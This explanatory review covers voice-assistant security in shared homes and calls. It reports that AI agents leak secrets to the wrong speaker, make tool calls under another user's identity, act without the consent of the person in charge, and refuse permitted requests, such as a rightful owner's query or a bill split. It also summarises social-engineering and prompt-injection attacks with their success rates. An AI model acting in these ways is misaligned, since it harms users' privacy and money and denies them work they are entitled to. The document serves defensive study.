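On the second task, Gemini disclosed the secret to the wrong person about 23% of the time. Judging by its other scores, it also refused the rightful owner about 24% of the time. It followed the conversations well enough to answer 98.7% of questions correctly when one speaker asked about a harmless fact another had mentioned. A test with 18 human volunteers gave broadly similar results. When the second speaker had a similar voice, the trained model's accuracy on the second task fell from 84% to 78%.

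Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the model itself must learn these boundaries. In their view, an external check either requires everyone to enrol or separates each user's history, so that nobody can ask about a shared conversation. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) addresses the second problem with a single memory store that labels each item with the people who may see it and checks the label before the item enters the model's context. Filtering the reply would be too late, because the secret would already be in the context. In the configuration tested, no known forbidden fact reached an unauthorised context.

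An external check still has the enrolment problem, because it depends on identifying the speaker. Even so, it looks safer than relying on a model that reveals about a quarter of secrets to the wrong person. The model could still help by suggesting that the assistant store Marta's appointment as private when she mentions it.

### Talking an agent into it

An attacker on the telephone can also try persuasion. For *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built voice agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company, and had GPT-4o play callers such as an impatient customer or a supposed insider. Each conversation could last up to ten turns. The agents verified callers with checks such as a security answer, not a voiceprint.

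In one set-up, the agents could read customer records directly, including the details used to verify callers. In the other, they could only query the database and receive results. The table shows the range of attack success across seven models from 2025 or earlier.

| Attack | Direct access to records | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past authentication | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Extracting private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
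| Gaining extra privileges | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Planting false instructions or records | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Wasting the agent's time | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The two zeros probably occurred because even a persuaded agent no longer had the answers to reveal and could not declare a caller verified on its own. But each model apparently faced only 50 attempts per type of attack, and no successes in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Human callers also got past the identity checks more often than the synthetic ones.

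Restricting access did not stop callers from misleading the agents in other ways. The success rate of planting false instructions rose against all five closed models (from 4.8% to 8.4% with GPT-4o, for example), though differences this small could be due to chance. A voiceprint would not solve this problem either, because a genuine customer would pass the voice check and could still talk the agent into raising a credit limit.

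### Acting in the wrong person's name

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four current commercial agents with groups of two to seven simulated users, each with their own goals and permissions. When an agent called a tool, it stated who had made the request, and the tool accepted that identity as true. Depending on the agent, between 21.8% and 71.8% of sessions contained at least one unauthorised call.

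In one session, five people were discussing a restaurant booking. Cameron, who had no access to the reservation, asked how many people it was for. Gemini 3.8 Live looked it up twice under Avery's identity and told him. It also refused to let Blake split the bill by item, which Blake was allowed to do.

A test that checks only whether the task was completed misses many unauthorised tool calls. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 65.4% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Live 65.0%, but the figures fell to 52.5% and 46.8% when Lin and colleagues excluded sessions with unauthorised calls. One remedy would be for a speaker verifier to send the requester's identity directly to the tool, so that the language model cannot alter it.

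Identifying each speaker correctly would not be enough if the model still decided what each speaker may do. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the audio with transcripts that named each speaker, two Gemini models still failed 10–22% of the cases on permissions and secrets. When the person in charge of an action had said nothing about it, open models went ahead in 33.3% of cases with transcripts and 28.6% with audio. An assistant should not treat silence as consent, and ordinary software can enforce that rule more reliably than a language model.

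### Asking for more evidence when more is at stake

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a voice match suggests that the speaker is Marta rather than someone else. It is the rate at which she passes the check divided by the rate at which the other speaker does. If she passes 97% of the time and an ordinary stranger passes 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 970, so a match is strong evidence that the speaker is Marta rather than a stranger. If a clone of her voice passes 80% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.2, so a match hardly helps to tell her from the clone.

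The assistant should therefore treat the voice as one signal among several, which could include whether Marta's phone is nearby, whether she has paid Ana before and whether the sum is unusual. The other signals help most when an attacker who has her voice cannot easily fake them too.

Step-up confirmation means asking for stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. Playing music might need no identity check, while reading messages might require a voice match and a check for live speech, and a payment might require Marta's approval on her phone. The bank itself should send the payee and amount to her phone, because if the language model wrote the text on the screen, a manipulated model could display "20 euros to Ana" while preparing a larger payment to someone else. Her approval must also apply only to the payment displayed.

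Asking Marta to say "yes" is weaker, because a cloned voice can say it too, but spoken confirmation still helps catch misheard words. Xu and colleagues cite Yuma Voice AI, a customer-service product. Its vendor says its agents get spoken confirmation before changing addresses or issuing refunds. Checking the result after a payment would reveal any remaining error, but might not recover the money.

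Confirmation has a cost of its own. If the phone asks about every song, Marta may start approving requests without reading them.

### Limiting tools and separating instructions from content

Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access that the current task needs. An assistant summarising a video needs neither email nor payments, so if the video contains an instruction to send money, the assistant has no payment tool to use. Wang, Kang and colleagues describe MiniScope, which works out how an agent's tools depend on each other and grants only the permissions required. *Aegis* applies the same principle to data by restricting database access, and its researchers tested this with speech.

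Some tasks do need a dangerous tool. If Marta says "pay this invoice", the assistant has to read the invoice and make a payment. Three defences try to stop the invoice from taking control:

- StruQ puts the user's instructions and outside data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instructions.
- Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the task the user set.
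- CaMeL derives the sequence of steps from the user's request alone, then restricts where data from other sources may go.

Under an approach like CaMeL's, the invoice could supply the amount but could not add a step that emails Marta's calendar. A further rule could require the account number to come from her saved payees, which would stop a thief from substituting another account. The approach works less well for a request such as "do what this letter asks", because the steps then depend on the letter.

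Researchers developed all three defences for text, where software can label what the user typed. A microphone combines Marta's voice, the television and any hidden command into one signal. If the assistant labels the whole recording "user", the separation gives an attacker's words the same protection as hers. Wang, Kang and colleagues conclude that the labels for source and addressee must stay attached from the sound to the tool call, but found little work that does this.

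### Keeping the source in memory

Labels can also disappear over time. Suppose the assistant overhears a television character say that Ana has changed banks and give her new account number. It saves the number as Ana's without recording where it came from. A week later Marta says "pay Ana". Her voice is genuine and her request is clear, but the account number came from the television.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) presents PPMF, a defence that keeps the source of each memory outside the text that the model summarises. If a claim q rests on observations o₁ to oₙ, its authority A is limited by the weakest of them:

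A(q) ≤ min(A(o₁), …, A(oₙ)).

Before a tool call, ordinary software compares this authority with the risk of the action. A fact from the television might be enough to choose a film but not to make a payment. Combining it with something Marta said would not raise its authority.

Such labels are easy to lose by accident. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that rebuilt each merged entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any source information not on the list. The developers added an automatic test to prevent this happening again. As with instruction separation, researchers have tested most memory defences without audio.

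### Fifteen requests in Marta's kitchen

The table shows how these measures apply to three operations. In this example, anyone may play music, only Marta may hear her messages or transfer her money, and transfers need approval on her phone. Each cell gives the intended result and the check that decides it.

| Who or what makes the request | Play music | Read Marta's messages | Transfer 200 euros |
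|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Allowed by the household rule | Allowed after a voice match | Allowed after approval on her phone |
| A guest | Allowed by the household rule | Refused by the voice check | Refused by the voice check |
| The television | Ignored by the addressee check | Ignored by the addressee check | Ignored by the addressee check |
| A clone of Marta's voice | Allowed by the household rule | Refused only if the spoof detector catches it | Refused on the phone if the detector misses it |
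| A video Marta asked about | Refused by the source label | Refused by the source label | Refused by the source label |

If the addressee check wrongly accepts speech from the television, the television may start some music, but the voice check should still protect the messages and the money. A failed source label is more serious, because the assistant might attribute the video's instruction to Marta, whose voice has already passed the voice check, and read out her messages. Her phone would still stop the transfer.

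Messages are the least protected, because a good voice clone only has to get past the spoof detector. Marta could require her phone for messages too, but she would lose much of the convenience of asking aloud.

### Costs for households and for people the system rejects

Strict rules burden some people more than others. Everyone who wants personal results has to enrol, and somebody has to decide what children, guests and carers may do. More voices also make mistakes more likely. When Lin and colleagues increased the group from two or three people to between four and seven, the success rates of the four agents with tools fell by 20–29% in relative terms. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants used around others, lists verifying which speaker owns which information as an unresolved problem.

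Checking the voice only for commands that need it reduces wrongful refusals. If only six of Marta's 30 daily commands need a match, a verifier with a 3% false rejection rate would wrongly refuse her about once every five or six days instead of about once a day. But someone the verifier rejects 20% of the time would still face more than one refusal a day.

Voices also change with age and illness. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) tested a system that recognises returning speakers and creates a profile for each new one. With fixed voiceprints and clean sound, it created 193 profiles for 60 people (a number inferred from the reported rates), so some people's histories were split across several profiles. Updating the voiceprints reduced this to 106 profiles, but about 2.5% of the turns that the system linked to existing profiles were assigned to the wrong person. Restricting the updates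 produced 113 profiles and lowered this error rate to about 0.05%. Updating is also a security risk, because a cloned voice that is accepted could gradually shift the voiceprint towards itself.

Xu and colleagues cite documented racial disparities in speech recognition and poor results on clinical speech that mixes languages. This evidence is about recognising words, so it doesn't show that speaker verifiers reject the same people more often. But a user the assistant mishears will have to correct and confirm more requests.

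People whom the verifier often rejects need another way to authenticate, such as a passcode or a fingerprint on a phone. It has to be as secure as the voice check, because an attacker will choose the easier route. Approval on a screen can exclude people who cannot see the display or hold a phone, and some of them depend most on voice control. A paired button or a phone that reads the payment details aloud before accepting a fingerprint might suit some of them better.
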